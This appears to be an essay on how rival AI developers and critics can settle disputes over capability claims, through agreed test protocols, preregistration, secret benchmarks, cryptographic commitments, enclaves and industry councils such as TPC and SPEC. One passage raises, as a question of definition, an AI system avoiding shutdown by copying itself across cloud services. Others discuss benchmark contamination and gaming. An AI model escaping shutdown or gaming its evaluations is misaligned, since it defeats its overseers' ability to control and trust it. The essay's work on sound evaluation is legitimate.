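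Disagreements about AI capabilities should be easier to settle than forecasts of catastrophe by 2100. A test of a model's coding ability can finish within days, and either side can repeat it. Two exchanges over METR's chart give some reason for optimism. One critic moved a forecast from 2039 to 2030 after METR's researchers found a fault in the analysis, and another accepted a correction about how METR defined its 80% horizon. Neither was a formal collaboration, but in both the critic could check a specific claim against shared data or code.

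The two sides would still have to define the ability precisely. A reader of Rosenberg and colleagues' summary asked whether avoiding shutdown would only require an AI system to copy itself across several commercial cloud services, or would require it to break into secure computing clusters, which the reader thought much harder. If opponents leave this open, each side can choose the definition that suits it once the results are known.

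It is also easier to prove that a model can do something than that it can't, since a failure may only reflect weak elicitation. Suppose Alder says its model cannot carry out an attack and Birch says it can. A success would prove Birch right, but after a failure Birch could always ask for a better scaffold. The companies therefore need to agree beforehand how much effort counts as a fair attempt. A failure would then support the narrower claim that the model could not carry out the attack with that much effort.

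Some of their disagreement might be about what the test means, as when Birch accepts Alder's 68% but rejects its announcement. For disputes that experiments can't easily settle, McQueen and Müller propose that the critic first state the strongest version of the claim, under its defender's supervision. The critic then raises objections, and the defender tries to answer them. The exchange succeeds if the defender finds a new and non-obvious answer or admits that the claim needs revising. Birch would have to make the best case that Alder's 200 bugs represent security work in general before attacking it. This might get Alder to narrow its announcement, though the forecasters understood each other's arguments well and still hardly changed their minds.

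Companies also have more to lose than most academics, because a bad result could drive away customers. Alder might withdraw as soon as the early scores looked poor. One remedy, suggested by the 2001 rules, is to give the arbiter the complete logs from the first run and the right to publish them with Birch if Alder leaves. Alder would have to accept those terms before it knew the results.

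## Agreeing on the question and the analysis before the run

Researchers can also commit to a method without an opponent by preregistering, which means publishing the question, the method and the decision rule before seeing any results. Medical researchers have registered trials for decades, and psychologists took it up after the Reproducibility Project, which repeated 100 published studies. As Vaccaro (2026) recounts in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, 97% of the originals had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did.

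The evidence that preregistration works is mixed. Vaccaro thinks it is working, because preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. But van den Akker and colleagues, whose 2024 comparison Vaccaro cites in support, found neither difference in psychology. Researchers also choose whether to preregister, so any difference may partly reflect who does it and which questions they study. Registered reports go further, because a journal's reviewers judge the plan before the study begins and the journal agrees to publish the results even if they are disappointing.

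### Many Labs 5

Some psychologists blamed the Reproducibility Project's failed replications on small samples and on replicators who had ignored experts' advice. According to the Center for Open Science's press release *Replications of replications* (2020), Many Labs 5 tested this explanation on ten studies whose original authors had reservations about the replication method. New teams revised each protocol on expert advice, put it through peer review and preregistered it. They ran the old and revised protocols side by side in several laboratories, with a median of about 1,280 participants per study, compared with 76 in the original studies.

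The revision made almost no difference. The median correlation was 0.05 with the revised protocols and 0.04 with the old ones, while the original studies had reported 0.37. At a correlation of 0.37, one variable accounts for about 14% of the variation in the other. At 0.05, it accounts for about 0.25%.

Expert review therefore didn't make these findings replicate, though it did address the complaint that nobody had listened to the experts. One member of the project warned that expert advice may have been unable to help studies that had already failed, and suggested testing its value on findings that are sound but hard to reproduce. Agent evaluations may be closer to that case, since a poor scaffold or a faulty grader can hide an ability that a model has.

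Another common complaint is that the replicators lacked skill. *No relationship between researcher impact and replication effect* examined 100 replications from five projects in which many laboratories ran the same study. In four projects, a measure of the researchers' expertise was not associated with the size of the effect. In the fifth, more experienced researchers got results closer to the overall result, which was zero. Skill probably matters more when testers may choose their own prompts and tools.

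### Thirty-one choices in an experiment with AI agents

Vaccaro lists 31 choices open to someone who runs behavioural experiments on AI agents, for example to see whether they bargain as people do. The choices fall into seven groups: the model and its settings, the scaffold, the prompts, the design, the handling of responses, the analysis and the reporting. Many cost almost nothing to vary. A researcher can try another prompt for a few cents without readers knowing.

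To show how much this matters, Vaccaro tested whether models are prone to anchoring, the human tendency to shift an estimate towards an irrelevant number. Nine models, five questions and several versions of the set-up gave 2,430 combinations. Results ranged from below 0 to above 1 on an index where 0 means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6. Some of that spread probably reflects real differences between the models, but a researcher could still have picked three models that agreed and presented them as a robust finding.

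Vaccaro proposes registering the exact model version, settings, token limits and full text of every prompt. The plan should also name the main outcome and the decision rule, say how to treat refusals and malformed answers, and fix the version and instructions of any LLM judge. Researchers who plan to test several models or prompts would list and report them all. They would also disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts they tried before settling on one.

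Vaccaro considers ordinary benchmarks less vulnerable because their tasks and scoring are fixed. That is true of multiple-choice tests, but agent benchmarks leave the scaffold, budget and number of attempts open, so they have much of the same problem.

Vaccaro argues that registration is useful even when anyone can rerun an experiment for a dollar, because cheap runs make it easier to search for a convenient result and published code shows only the version the researcher kept. A dishonest researcher could still run everything first and register afterwards. Disclosure rules only make that riskier. In a capability test, drawing the tasks after registration is a better defence.

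When one side registers the plan alone, the opponent also has no say in it. For example, CAISI committed to its benchmarks before testing DeepSeek V4 Pro, but DeepSeek had no part in choosing them.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025), a test of AI reasoning whose scoring no critic had agreed to. They gave reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, four kinds of puzzle that could be made steadily larger. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so eight disks take 255. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's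 agent unless their own agent is there too.

The models could write up to 64,000 tokens, and Shojaee and colleagues analysed 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to almost zero on every puzzle. Near that point the models also began to reason less, even though they had most of their tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities".

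Alex Lawsen replied the same month with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), written mostly by Anthropic's Claude Opus. Lawsen later said the reply was meant as satire (quoted in Kellogg, 2025), but one of its points was plainly right. A three-person boat cannot carry six or more pairs across the river under the puzzle's rules, so Apple's test had marked models wrong for failing to solve impossible puzzles.

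Lawsen's objection about output limits was weaker. An early version assumed that models rewrite the full move list at every step, which would exhaust 64,000 tokens at about seven disks. In practice they write the list once. At ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks, and most models failed before nine. Lawsen then argued that models choose to stop, and quoted one that wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". That can't be the whole explanation, because Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move in an eight-disk puzzle typically came at around move 40.

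In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible crossings and the towers of more than 12 disks but kept their conclusion. They noted that models mostly failed River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

Two replications separated the objections further. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable crossings. The model reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four but struggled with five pairs in a boat for three, so the number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty. On the Tower of Hanoi, it still failed at around eight disks, even when asked for only a few moves at a time. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) also found that performance collapsed by eight disks, though no answer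 hit the token limit. Letting models move one disk at a time while software tracked the puzzle worsened performance because they got stuck in loops. Su and colleagues ran each test only once, so their exact thresholds are uncertain.

The failures on the Tower of Hanoi were therefore real, but researchers still disagreed about what they meant. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) argues that the models knew the procedure but made mistakes carrying it out. If a model gets each move right with probability p, and one error ruins the solution, it completes n moves with probability pⁿ. At 99.9% accuracy per move, it would solve an eight-disk tower 77% of the time, and at 99% only 8%. A small error rate can thus look like a sudden collapse. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error before move 50 with 12 disks and after move 100 with 10, which a constant error rate wouldn't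 predict.

Later that year, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, completed a Hanoi puzzle of more than a million moves. Their scaffold asked for one move per call and repeated the call until one answer led every other by a set number of votes. Suppose each call is right 99% of the time and all the wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case. The chance that the wrong answer wins is then:

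(1 − p)ᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

where p is the chance that a call is right and k is the required lead. With a lead of four votes, this is about one in 100 million. Whether a language model "can" solve a large tower thus depends on whether the test allows such a scaffold.

Agreeing on scoring before the run would have removed the impossible river-crossing puzzles if the agreement had required a known solution for every puzzle. It could also have prevented most of the argument about length, by checking that each solution fitted within the output limit and deciding how to mark an answer that a model deliberately cut short. The two sides would still have had to choose which ability to test. Lawsen asked models for a program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, and nearly all the answers in a small trial were right, but writing a textbook program is a different task from listing 32,767 moves. Even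 after the two sides had chosen a task, no scoring rule could have established whether an error at move 40 was a failure of reasoning.

### A protocol for Alder and Birch

Suppose Alder announces that its new model can do a day's software work by itself, and Birch denies it. They appoint an arbiter whom both trust and sign these rules:

1. The estimand is the share of day-long tasks that the model completes at its first attempt, without human help, using a given scaffold and token budget. A day-long task is a change to a Python project that two experienced programmers, both new to the project, complete in six to ten hours on average. Both must finish it.
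2. Alder names one exact version of the model on the day of signing and keeps it available for a year.
3. The companies agree on a list of 1,000 active projects. The arbiter draws projects by public lottery, takes one change made after the signing from each, and pays programmers to time it. The first 100 qualifying tasks form the test, and the next 20 are reserves.
4. Each company chooses one scaffold that is already public. A scaffold must solve at least 16 of 20 one-hour practice tasks, so that Birch can't enter one that barely works.
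5. The arbiter runs every attempt with 20 million tokens and no internet access. Parallel copies of the model and discarded drafts count towards the limit. If more than two of the 20 practice attempts with either scaffold run out of tokens, the arbiter doubles the limit for both.
6. An attempt fails if the model refuses, stops early or runs out of tokens. If the computing environment crashes, the arbiter repeats the attempt, and a second crash makes the task invalid.
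7. Before the run, the arbiter checks that each task's official solution passes its tests and that the unchanged code fails them. Either company may challenge a task until the scores come out. Three outside programmers decide without knowing whether the model solved it. The next reserve replaces an invalid task under both scaffolds, and if the reserves run out, the result is "undecided".
8. Each company appoints an analysis team. Both teams write their scoring code before the run, compare results on the practice logs, and then score the real logs separately. The arbiter resolves any difference task by task, using the written rules.
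9. The arbiter answers questions that nobody foresaw, in writing, within five working days and without seeing the scores. If two answers are equally reasonable, the teams score the test both ways. If that leads to different rows of the table below, the result is "undecided".

| Tasks solved out of 100 | What Alder concedes | What Birch concedes |
|---|---|---|
| 61 or more with both scaffolds | Nothing | The model can do most day-long tasks of this kind, and does not depend on Alder's scaffold |
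| 61 or more with only one scaffold | The claim holds only with that scaffold, and the announcement must name it | The model can do most of these tasks with that scaffold |
| 39 or fewer with both scaffolds | The model can't do most of these tasks within this budget, and Alder withdraws the announcement | A better scaffold or a larger budget might change the result |
| Anything else | Undecided: Alder may not cite the test as support | Undecided: Birch may not cite the test as support |

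The thresholds allow for chance. If the model's true success rate were 50% with each scaffold, it would reach 61 with a given scaffold less than 2% of the time, so Birch would wrongly concede in fewer than 4% of such tests. The model would reach 61 about 98% of the time if its true rate were 70%, but less than half the time if it were 60%, so the companies should expect "undecided" if the model is only slightly better than Alder needs. Using 400 tasks would halve the margin of error, but timing even 120 takes about 1,900 hours of programmers' work, plus the hours spent on tasks that don't qualify.

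The concessions are deliberately limited. McQueen and Müller think it is often unrealistic to expect either side to give up its whole position, at least in deeply theoretical disputes. Birch can sign this table without agreeing to accept everything Alder says about its model.

### Delay, stalling and narrow questions

Long negotiations are a serious problem when models change every few months. The Transparent Psi Project's nine months of negotiation lasted longer than the lag CAISI estimated between DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier. Alder and Birch could save time by agreeing on rules that apply to any model and naming the version last, but they would still need fresh tasks for each test. With a delay, customers would soon learn little from a failure about what they could buy, though a success would still be informative after Alder released a stronger model.

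Either company could also stall, Alder to keep selling on an untested claim and Birch to keep doubting it. Deadlines would help. Silence would count as consent, and the arbiter could publish the draft with each side's remaining objections. Even willing partners often don't finish. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* describes a project that selected 193 experiments to repeat, published peer-reviewed plans for 87 and completed 50. Some of the obstacles, such as obtaining biological materials, have no close equivalent in software.

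The agreed question may also be too narrow. Alder and Birch would learn about changes to Python projects that automatic tests can check, but not about deciding what to build or working with a customer. The rules also require both programmers to finish, which leaves out the hardest tasks and so favours Alder. Shojaee and colleagues similarly acknowledge that their puzzles represent "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks".

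Vaccaro accepts that a fixed plan can force researchers to report an analysis they now think is inferior, and recommends publishing other analyses alongside it, labelled as exploratory. Alder and Birch could each add their own tests this way, such as tasks that one of the programmers failed. Those results would not change who concedes what, but the two parties could use them to choose the question for their next agreement.

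## Letting an opponent check a test that must stay secret

Alder and Birch's agreement avoids secrecy by using fresh tasks for each test, which takes about 1,900 hours of programmers' work. Most evaluators reuse tasks, so they have to choose between contamination and secrecy.

Models can learn the contents of a published test. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite the example of GPT-4, which in 2023 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces but none of ten recent ones. In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) report that every major language model they tested knew in detail the standard test datasets of Kaggle, a company that hosts AI competitions.

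Even a private test can leak, because testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to its maker's servers. Sculley and colleagues would treat a test as leaked once the questions are sent, though they worked at Kaggle, which benefits if the field turns to competitions with new tasks. A company that logs the questions may never train on them, but an opponent can't check whether it did.

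Outsiders also cannot check private tests for bias. Scale AI ranks models on unpublished tests and produces training data for clients. Truong and colleagues warn that the training data may resemble the tests, which would favour those clients' models.

### Publishing the design and hiding the content

Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private and making its design public. The content consists of the questions, the answer key, the rule for deciding whether an answer matches the key, and the formula that combines the results into one score. The design consists of the ability the test is meant to measure and the evidence that its scores measure it. For example, the owner of the SAT, a US university entrance exam, keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

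This split hides too much from a hostile party because it keeps the scoring rule secret. Singapore's GSM8K score was more than 6 points too low, partly because of how its software extracted answers, and nobody could have found that problem from a description of the test's purpose. Truong and colleagues want to hide scoring formulas because developers optimise for them. Their example is Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models. Meta reportedly tested 27 versions of Llama 4 there and published only the strongest. A secret formula wouldn't have prevented that, since Meta could still have picked the version with the highest score. Evaluators can usually publish the code that marks answers while keeping the answers secret.

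### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred difficult maths problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. Its methods were public and nearly all its problems were secret, yet it led to a dispute about trust. Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024 but did not disclose OpenAI's involvement until December, when OpenAI announced a record score for its o3 model.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a planned set of 50. Many of the mathematicians hadn't known that an AI company was paying. Epoch AI could test any model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. A rival who doubted the score of OpenAI's o3 could therefore examine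 the test only if OpenAI agreed. In a reply to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI added that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally.

OpenAI had reported that o3 solved more than 25% of the problems. In April 2025, Epoch AI tested the released version and got about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a stronger scaffold, more computing power or different problems, since OpenAI used a set of 180 and Epoch AI used a set of 290. The released model also differed from the one OpenAI had tested.

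The choice of problems probably can't explain the whole gap. A model that scored 25% on 180 problems solved 45 of them. If the larger set included those 180, the same model would have scored at least 15.5% on it, even if it had failed every added problem. Training on the solutions doesn't explain the gap well either, because OpenAI had access to most of the solutions in both sets, so training on them should have raised both scores.

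Epoch AI has since been much more open about what OpenAI can see. By the time it tested GPT-5.4 Pro in 2026, OpenAI had all 290 problems in the main set but the solutions to only 237, and it had 28 of the 48 problems in a harder set called Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports the results separately:

| | Solutions OpenAI had | Solutions held out |
|---|---|---|
| Main set | 52% | 42% |
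| Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |

Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant, and the Tier 4 difference is in the opposite direction from what cheating would produce. But with only 53 held-out solutions in the main set, the margin of error on the ten-point difference there is about 15 points, so the comparison could easily miss a moderate advantage. Testing a model from a company that had seen none of the solutions would help, because the same ten-point gap in that model would mean the held-out problems are harder.

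Faulty problems mattered more than OpenAI's access. Epoch AI once knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems and assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious, according to its *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. In June 2026, after an AI-assisted review, it corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% in total (its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists the changes). *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models ranked in a similar order on the new version but all scored higher. The old scores had therefore understated AI's ability at maths.

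Publishing the problems might have exposed these errors sooner, but perhaps not by much. One of the ten main-set problems that Epoch AI had made public also contained an error. Epoch AI corrected it in January 2026, almost a year after the date on that public set, and found that several models had been correctly answering the question as written.

Some tests do not need to be secret. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduces 68 problems, associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, that were unsolved in August 2026. Models must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets software check proofs. No answer key exists, so none can leak, and an opponent can check a proof without trusting Epoch AI. This approach works only when software can verify an answer that nobody knew beforehand, and a problem stops being a fair test once someone publishes a solution.

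### Logs, retired items and commitments

When a test does need secret answers, the evaluator can publish the result on every item, with a number in place of each question. Birch could then recompute Alder's 68% and its margin of error, but would have to trust that the tasks were fair and that the model gave the recorded answers. Item-level results are more useful to someone who already has the questions. If OpenAI had published which of the 180 problems o3 solved, Epoch AI could have compared that run with its own, problem by problem. Full transcripts would reveal more, but they contain the questions, so Epoch AI publishes them only for FrontierMath's public problems.

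An evaluator can also retire old items and release them along with the transcripts. Opponents can then check the marking themselves, but must assume the current items are just as good. The evaluator also has to replace the released items, and developers can use them to generate similar training material.

Opponents may also suspect that the evaluator changed the test after seeing the results. A cryptographic commitment rules this out. Before the run, Alder combines its test file with a long random number and puts both through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string called a hash. Alder publishes the hash and keeps the file secret. When Alder releases the file and the random number, Birch recomputes the hash and checks that it matches. Finding a different file with the same hash is practically impossible. Without the random number, Birch could hash every likely answer to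 a short question and see which one matched.

The commitment proves only that the test and answer key haven't changed since Alder published the hash. The questions could still be bad, or Alder could have run them on a different model from the one it named. Alder could also commit to ten tests and reveal only the most flattering one, so it has to announce beforehand which hash belongs to which claim.

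*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes PeerBench, a prototype in which independent volunteers write tests for AI models. Each writer uses hashes to commit to the questions and scoring rules, and later to the models' raw answers. Random numbers from a public source that no participant controls then determine which items the writer reveals. Other writers check these items against the hashes and rerun them. If each item has its own hash, a writer can reveal some and keep the rest secret.

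### How many items to open

Suppose Alder's harness misgraded 5% of the items and Birch opens 60 at random. Each has a 95% chance of being correctly graded, so the chance that Birch finds at least one error is:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

For a test of only 200 tasks, the exact figure is 97%, because Birch never draws the same task twice. If the error rate is 1%, however, checking 60 tasks from a large test would reveal an error only 45% of the time, and Birch would need to check about 300 to get back to 95%.

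Because Birch suspects that the score is too high, it can do better by drawing only from the 136 tasks that Alder counted as fixed. If the true score were 50% or less, at least 36 of those passes would be false, and ten random draws would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. A critic who thinks the test understates the model's ability should draw from the 64 failures instead.

These figures assume that Birch recognises every error it sees, but it may miss some. Epoch AI could read every problem in FrontierMath, and for a long time it knew of few of the errors. If Birch's engineers notice only half of the misgraded items they see, the 95% chance falls to 78%.

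Finding an error doesn't refute the score either. If Birch finds three misgraded tasks among the 60, the error rate for the whole test is probably between 1% and 14%. Even if it were 14%, with every error in Alder's favour, the model would still have fixed 54% of the bugs, which is enough to support the claim that it fixed most of them. But errors at that rate could erase a claimed lead of four points over Birch's model.

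The check also uses up 60 of the 200 tasks, because Birch could train its own models on whatever it opens.

### Giving the test to someone else

If a third party holds the test items, neither company has to show them to the other. Opponents then have to trust the third party, and funding can undermine that trust, as FrontierMath shows. For a newer benchmark of unsolved maths problems, Epoch AI commits on its *FrontierMath* page to offering its checking programs for a fee, on the same terms for everyone and with no exclusive access.

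A third party also protects the questions much better if it receives the model and runs the test itself. In NIST's face-recognition tests, companies submit their software and NIST runs it on images the companies never see. But AI companies have strong reasons not to hand over their best models. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that both the model's owner and the evaluator need privacy, and that current methods protect the evaluator's privacy particularly poorly.

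Wohnig and colleagues want every model to take a supervised exam in a sealed computing environment that logs and signs all inputs and outputs. This would prove that the models faced identical conditions, if whoever runs the environment is honest. PeerBench's own workflow falls short of this because the test writers send their questions to servers that the companies provide. A company could log the questions or secretly pass them to a stronger model. PeerBench limits the damage from logging by using each question for only one round, which lasts about a month, and by scoring only models released before the questions were written.

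People who write tests for PeerBench also put up a deposit that they can lose for misconduct, and they review one another's tests. A reviewer whose ratings differ from the final consensus loses reputation, which might discourage a reviewer from reporting a fault that everyone else missed. Wohnig and colleagues leave a collusion-resistant scoring system to future work.

### Secure hardware

Special hardware can let a company and an evaluator run a test together without either seeing the other's secrets. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area of a computer whose memory even the computer's operator can't read. The processor can also sign a statement about which software is running inside. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a system that uses both features:

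1. The enclave starts from published software and creates an encryption key. The processor's signed statement proves that this software, and nothing else, controls the key.
2. The company encrypts its model so that only the enclave can read it, and the evaluator does the same with the test.
3. The enclave runs the test and releases only the overall score.
4. The enclave publishes a signed statement that links the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions.

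Customers could later check that the model answering them has the same hash as the model that took the test. Such a check would have shown whether the o3 that OpenAI tested in December was the one it released in April.

Schnabl and colleagues demonstrated the system on Amazon's cloud with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU). (Their figure of 21.7 times compares a GPU with an ordinary processor that has no enclave.) It was also about 110 times slower. They had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave's memory, and it scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test where the GPU version scored 58.9%. So a genuine signed score can describe a weaker model than the one the company sells.

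This prototype would be too slow for Alder's test, which could use 1.2 billion tokens (200 bugs, three attempts each and up to two million tokens per attempt). At the prototype's rates, that would cost about $70,000, which a large company could afford, but a single machine would need about 20 years. Schnabl and colleagues expect secure GPUs to cut the extra cost to as little as five times the cost of normal use, but they noted in 2025 that the protection did not extend across several GPUs, which the largest models need.

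Both sides must also trust the hardware's manufacturer. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the processor's signature ultimately depends on the manufacturer's keys. A Chinese company might not accept a signature that depends on an American manufacturer, or the reverse. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test on several manufacturers' hardware, so that each side can rely on the one it trusts. But a flaw in any one manufacturer's hardware could expose the model and the questions.

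An enclave also can't detect errors in the answer key. It would have signed scores on the old version of FrontierMath even though some of the problems were faulty, so opponents would still need to inspect a random sample of the items.

### Proofs that need no trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret data it used. Alder could commit to its model, run it on a committed test, and prove that this model produced these answers. Birch could verify the proof without seeing the model or trusting any manufacturer.

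The difficulty is that proofs take a long time to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an existing system, zkLLM, on Llama 2 7B, an old and small model. Proving one inference (one pass of the model over a text) took 388 seconds, and checking the proof took about 2.4 seconds. A test of 500 multiple-choice questions, with one inference each, would need about 54 hours of proving. Proving the work of an agent that processes millions of tokens would take far longer.

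*NanoZK* (2026) proves each layer of a model separately. Each proof is smaller than 4 kilobytes, but the largest layers tested were 768 numbers wide, compared with 4,096 in Llama 2 7B. Proving one of a layer's two main parts took about 6.3 seconds at every size tested, while the other part took longer as the model grew.

*Towards Verifiable AI* also proposes a much faster method, which produces a proof in milliseconds and checks it in about 12 milliseconds. It is faster because it opens only one path through the model's calculations, much as Birch opens only a sample of Alder's items. Checking a sample gives a weaker guarantee than proving the whole calculation, and each check reveals the part of the model along its path. The proofs are also larger, at about 3.4 megabytes.

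Proving a score cannot rule out contamination, because the proof would still be valid if the model had memorised the answers. Proofs about training might eventually help, if a company could show that its training data did not include the test. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates the resources needed to prove training for models with 0.125 to 13 billion parameters. It adds up separately measured operations, so it does not demonstrate a proof of a complete training run.

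No one seems to have published a zero-knowledge proof of a leading model's score on an agent test. For now, opponents who can't agree on a third party would do better to use secure hardware, if they can agree on its manufacturer.

### Weapons and cyberattacks

Retiring old items doesn't work for some safety tests. A question about how to make a pathogen more dangerous, with a detailed correct answer, is just as harmful after the evaluator stops using it.

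The UK government's AISI reported that members of the international network of AI institutes saw it as an open question what evaluators should share. Canada's institute proposed an answer in July 2026 in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by the Canadian ministry ISED. It recommended that evaluators be as transparent as possible by default and, at a minimum, disclose the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the uncertainty in the results, and any conflicts of interest. Disclosing conflicts of interest would have covered OpenAI's role in FrontierMath.

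For datasets about weapons or cyberattacks, ISED recommends withholding the questions and explaining how the evaluator created and validated them, perhaps with invented examples. It would give the public enough information to understand the result. Trusted bodies such as government institutes can receive more sensitive details, and developers may need the full findings to fix their models.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has a similar scheme for biological tests, with information for the public, for trusted experts only, or for nobody outside. But its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* would share information more widely only with high confidence that doing so is safe, whereas ISED starts from openness and then considers what to hold back. When the danger is uncertain, the Forum's approach would tend to keep more from critics, including evidence that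 might embarrass a company.

Neither scheme helps much when the opponent is a rival government, because a US agency is unlikely to count a Chinese institute as a trusted body. The institute could not find a broken question from a description and some invented examples, just as it cannot find one in the private benchmarks CAISI used to evaluate DeepSeek's model.

Commitments still work when a test must stay secret, because a hash reveals nothing about a dangerous question. The two governments could publish hashes of their tests before the run and let experts from a third country, whom both had cleared, read items chosen by public lottery. The experts would report only how many they found misgraded. Neither government would then depend on the other's marking, though everyone else would have to trust the experts.

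## Institutions in which rivals check each other's results

Alder and Birch would have to find an arbiter, write rules and agree on a checking scheme to settle a single dispute. Rivals in some other fields have worked under shared rules for decades, and we can see how the losers responded.

### Database companies and the TPC

In the mid-1980s, computer and database companies advertised their speed on two loosely defined benchmarks, and often dropped requirements that would have slowed their systems. In August 1988, the analyst Omri Serlin persuaded eight companies to form the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) (Shanley, 1998, *Origins of the TPC and the first 10 years*). Its benchmarks measure how many transactions, such as bank withdrawals, a system can process, and the system's cost. Member companies fund the council through dues and a fee for each result.

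At first the TPC only required companies to publish a full report on each test. Rivals read the reports and complained, but there was no procedure for hearing complaints. In 1990 and 1991 the TPC gave that job to a technical board, which investigates each challenge and makes a recommendation. The TPC's members then vote on the recommendation.

In 1993 the Standish Group, a consulting firm, accused Oracle of adding an option to its database software only to raise its benchmark score. Oracle replied that it had followed the rules, and Shanley concedes that it had a point, because the rules didn't forbid such features. The TPC never ruled on the accusation, but it banned features designed mainly to improve benchmark results without helping customers, and it began requiring a certified auditor to approve every result before publication. Oracle withdrew all its results by October 1994 without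 testing whether the ban covered its option, but it stayed in the TPC.

On the TPC's main benchmarks, the company that runs a test also chooses its auditor and pays them directly (TPC, 2024). Competitors are the main check on this obvious conflict of interest. The company's report must be detailed enough for another member to recreate the result, and members have 60 days to challenge it. The company can't avoid this review by withdrawing the result.

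The best-documented challenge concerned a speed record that Bill Gates announced in February 2000 for Microsoft's database software, running on a cluster of Compaq computers. Computerworld's *Benchmarking Group Withdraws Microsoft SQL Rating* (2000) reports that the TPC struck the record from its list about five months later, after a confidential challenge. The software could not update the primary key, the field that identifies each record, when a database was spread over several machines. Microsoft called the rule requiring this feature ambiguous and said that its absence had not materially affected the speed. It added the feature anyway and repeated the test, which one analyst thought could easily cost $1 million.

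*Microsoft Resubmits Withdrawn Benchmarks* (Bekker, 2000) reports that the new score on the same hardware was 229,913 transactions per minute, up from 227,079. Microsoft was therefore probably right that the fault had not inflated its score. Some trade reports named Oracle as the challenger. If they were right, the challenge also hurt Oracle, because ten older results on Oracle and Sybase databases disappeared from the list within a month of the ruling. The ruling came too late to help Microsoft's competitors much, because Microsoft had already used the record in its marketing for months and IBM had just published a score almost twice as high.

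Fines seem to matter less than publicity. In 2009 Oracle advertised that a system it had built with Sun would be faster than IBM's, before publishing a result to prove it. CIO's *Oracle fined by TPC over benchmarking claims* reports that the TPC fined Oracle $10,000. That was a trivial sum for a company that size. The TPC also announced the violation publicly, which its spokesman said it had never done before, according to eWEEK's *Oracle Fined, Reprimanded for Unsubstantiated Benchmark Claim in Ad*. The TPC's most severe penalty is expulsion.

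One TPC rule would suit AI evaluations particularly well. It applies when a company tests a competitor's product without permission, and so gains nothing from a good score. The result stays private for 60 days, and members can challenge it by arguing that the tester did not make a good-faith effort to get the best performance. Chinese developers have no comparable way to object before CAISI publishes a test of their models.

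### SPEC and the Intel compiler

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) is a similar consortium, best known for its tests of processors. For its CPU 2017 benchmark, SPEC requires companies to disclose their hardware, software and tuning options, and it has a procedure for handling results that break the rules.

In February 2024, SPEC ruled against a version of Intel's compiler, the software that translates programs into processor instructions. The compiler apparently contained an optimisation aimed at one part of the benchmark. SPEC added a warning to the affected results and stopped publishing new ones from that version. ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) gave an early count, and Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* later put it at more than 2,600.

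Disclosure probably made the correction much easier, because each result listed the compiler used. It did not prevent the problem, since SPEC had published all those results before it objected. If someone discovered that a benchmark had leaked into an AI model's training data, a public list of scores that gives the exact model version for each would allow the same kind of mass correction.

### MLPerf's review by competitors

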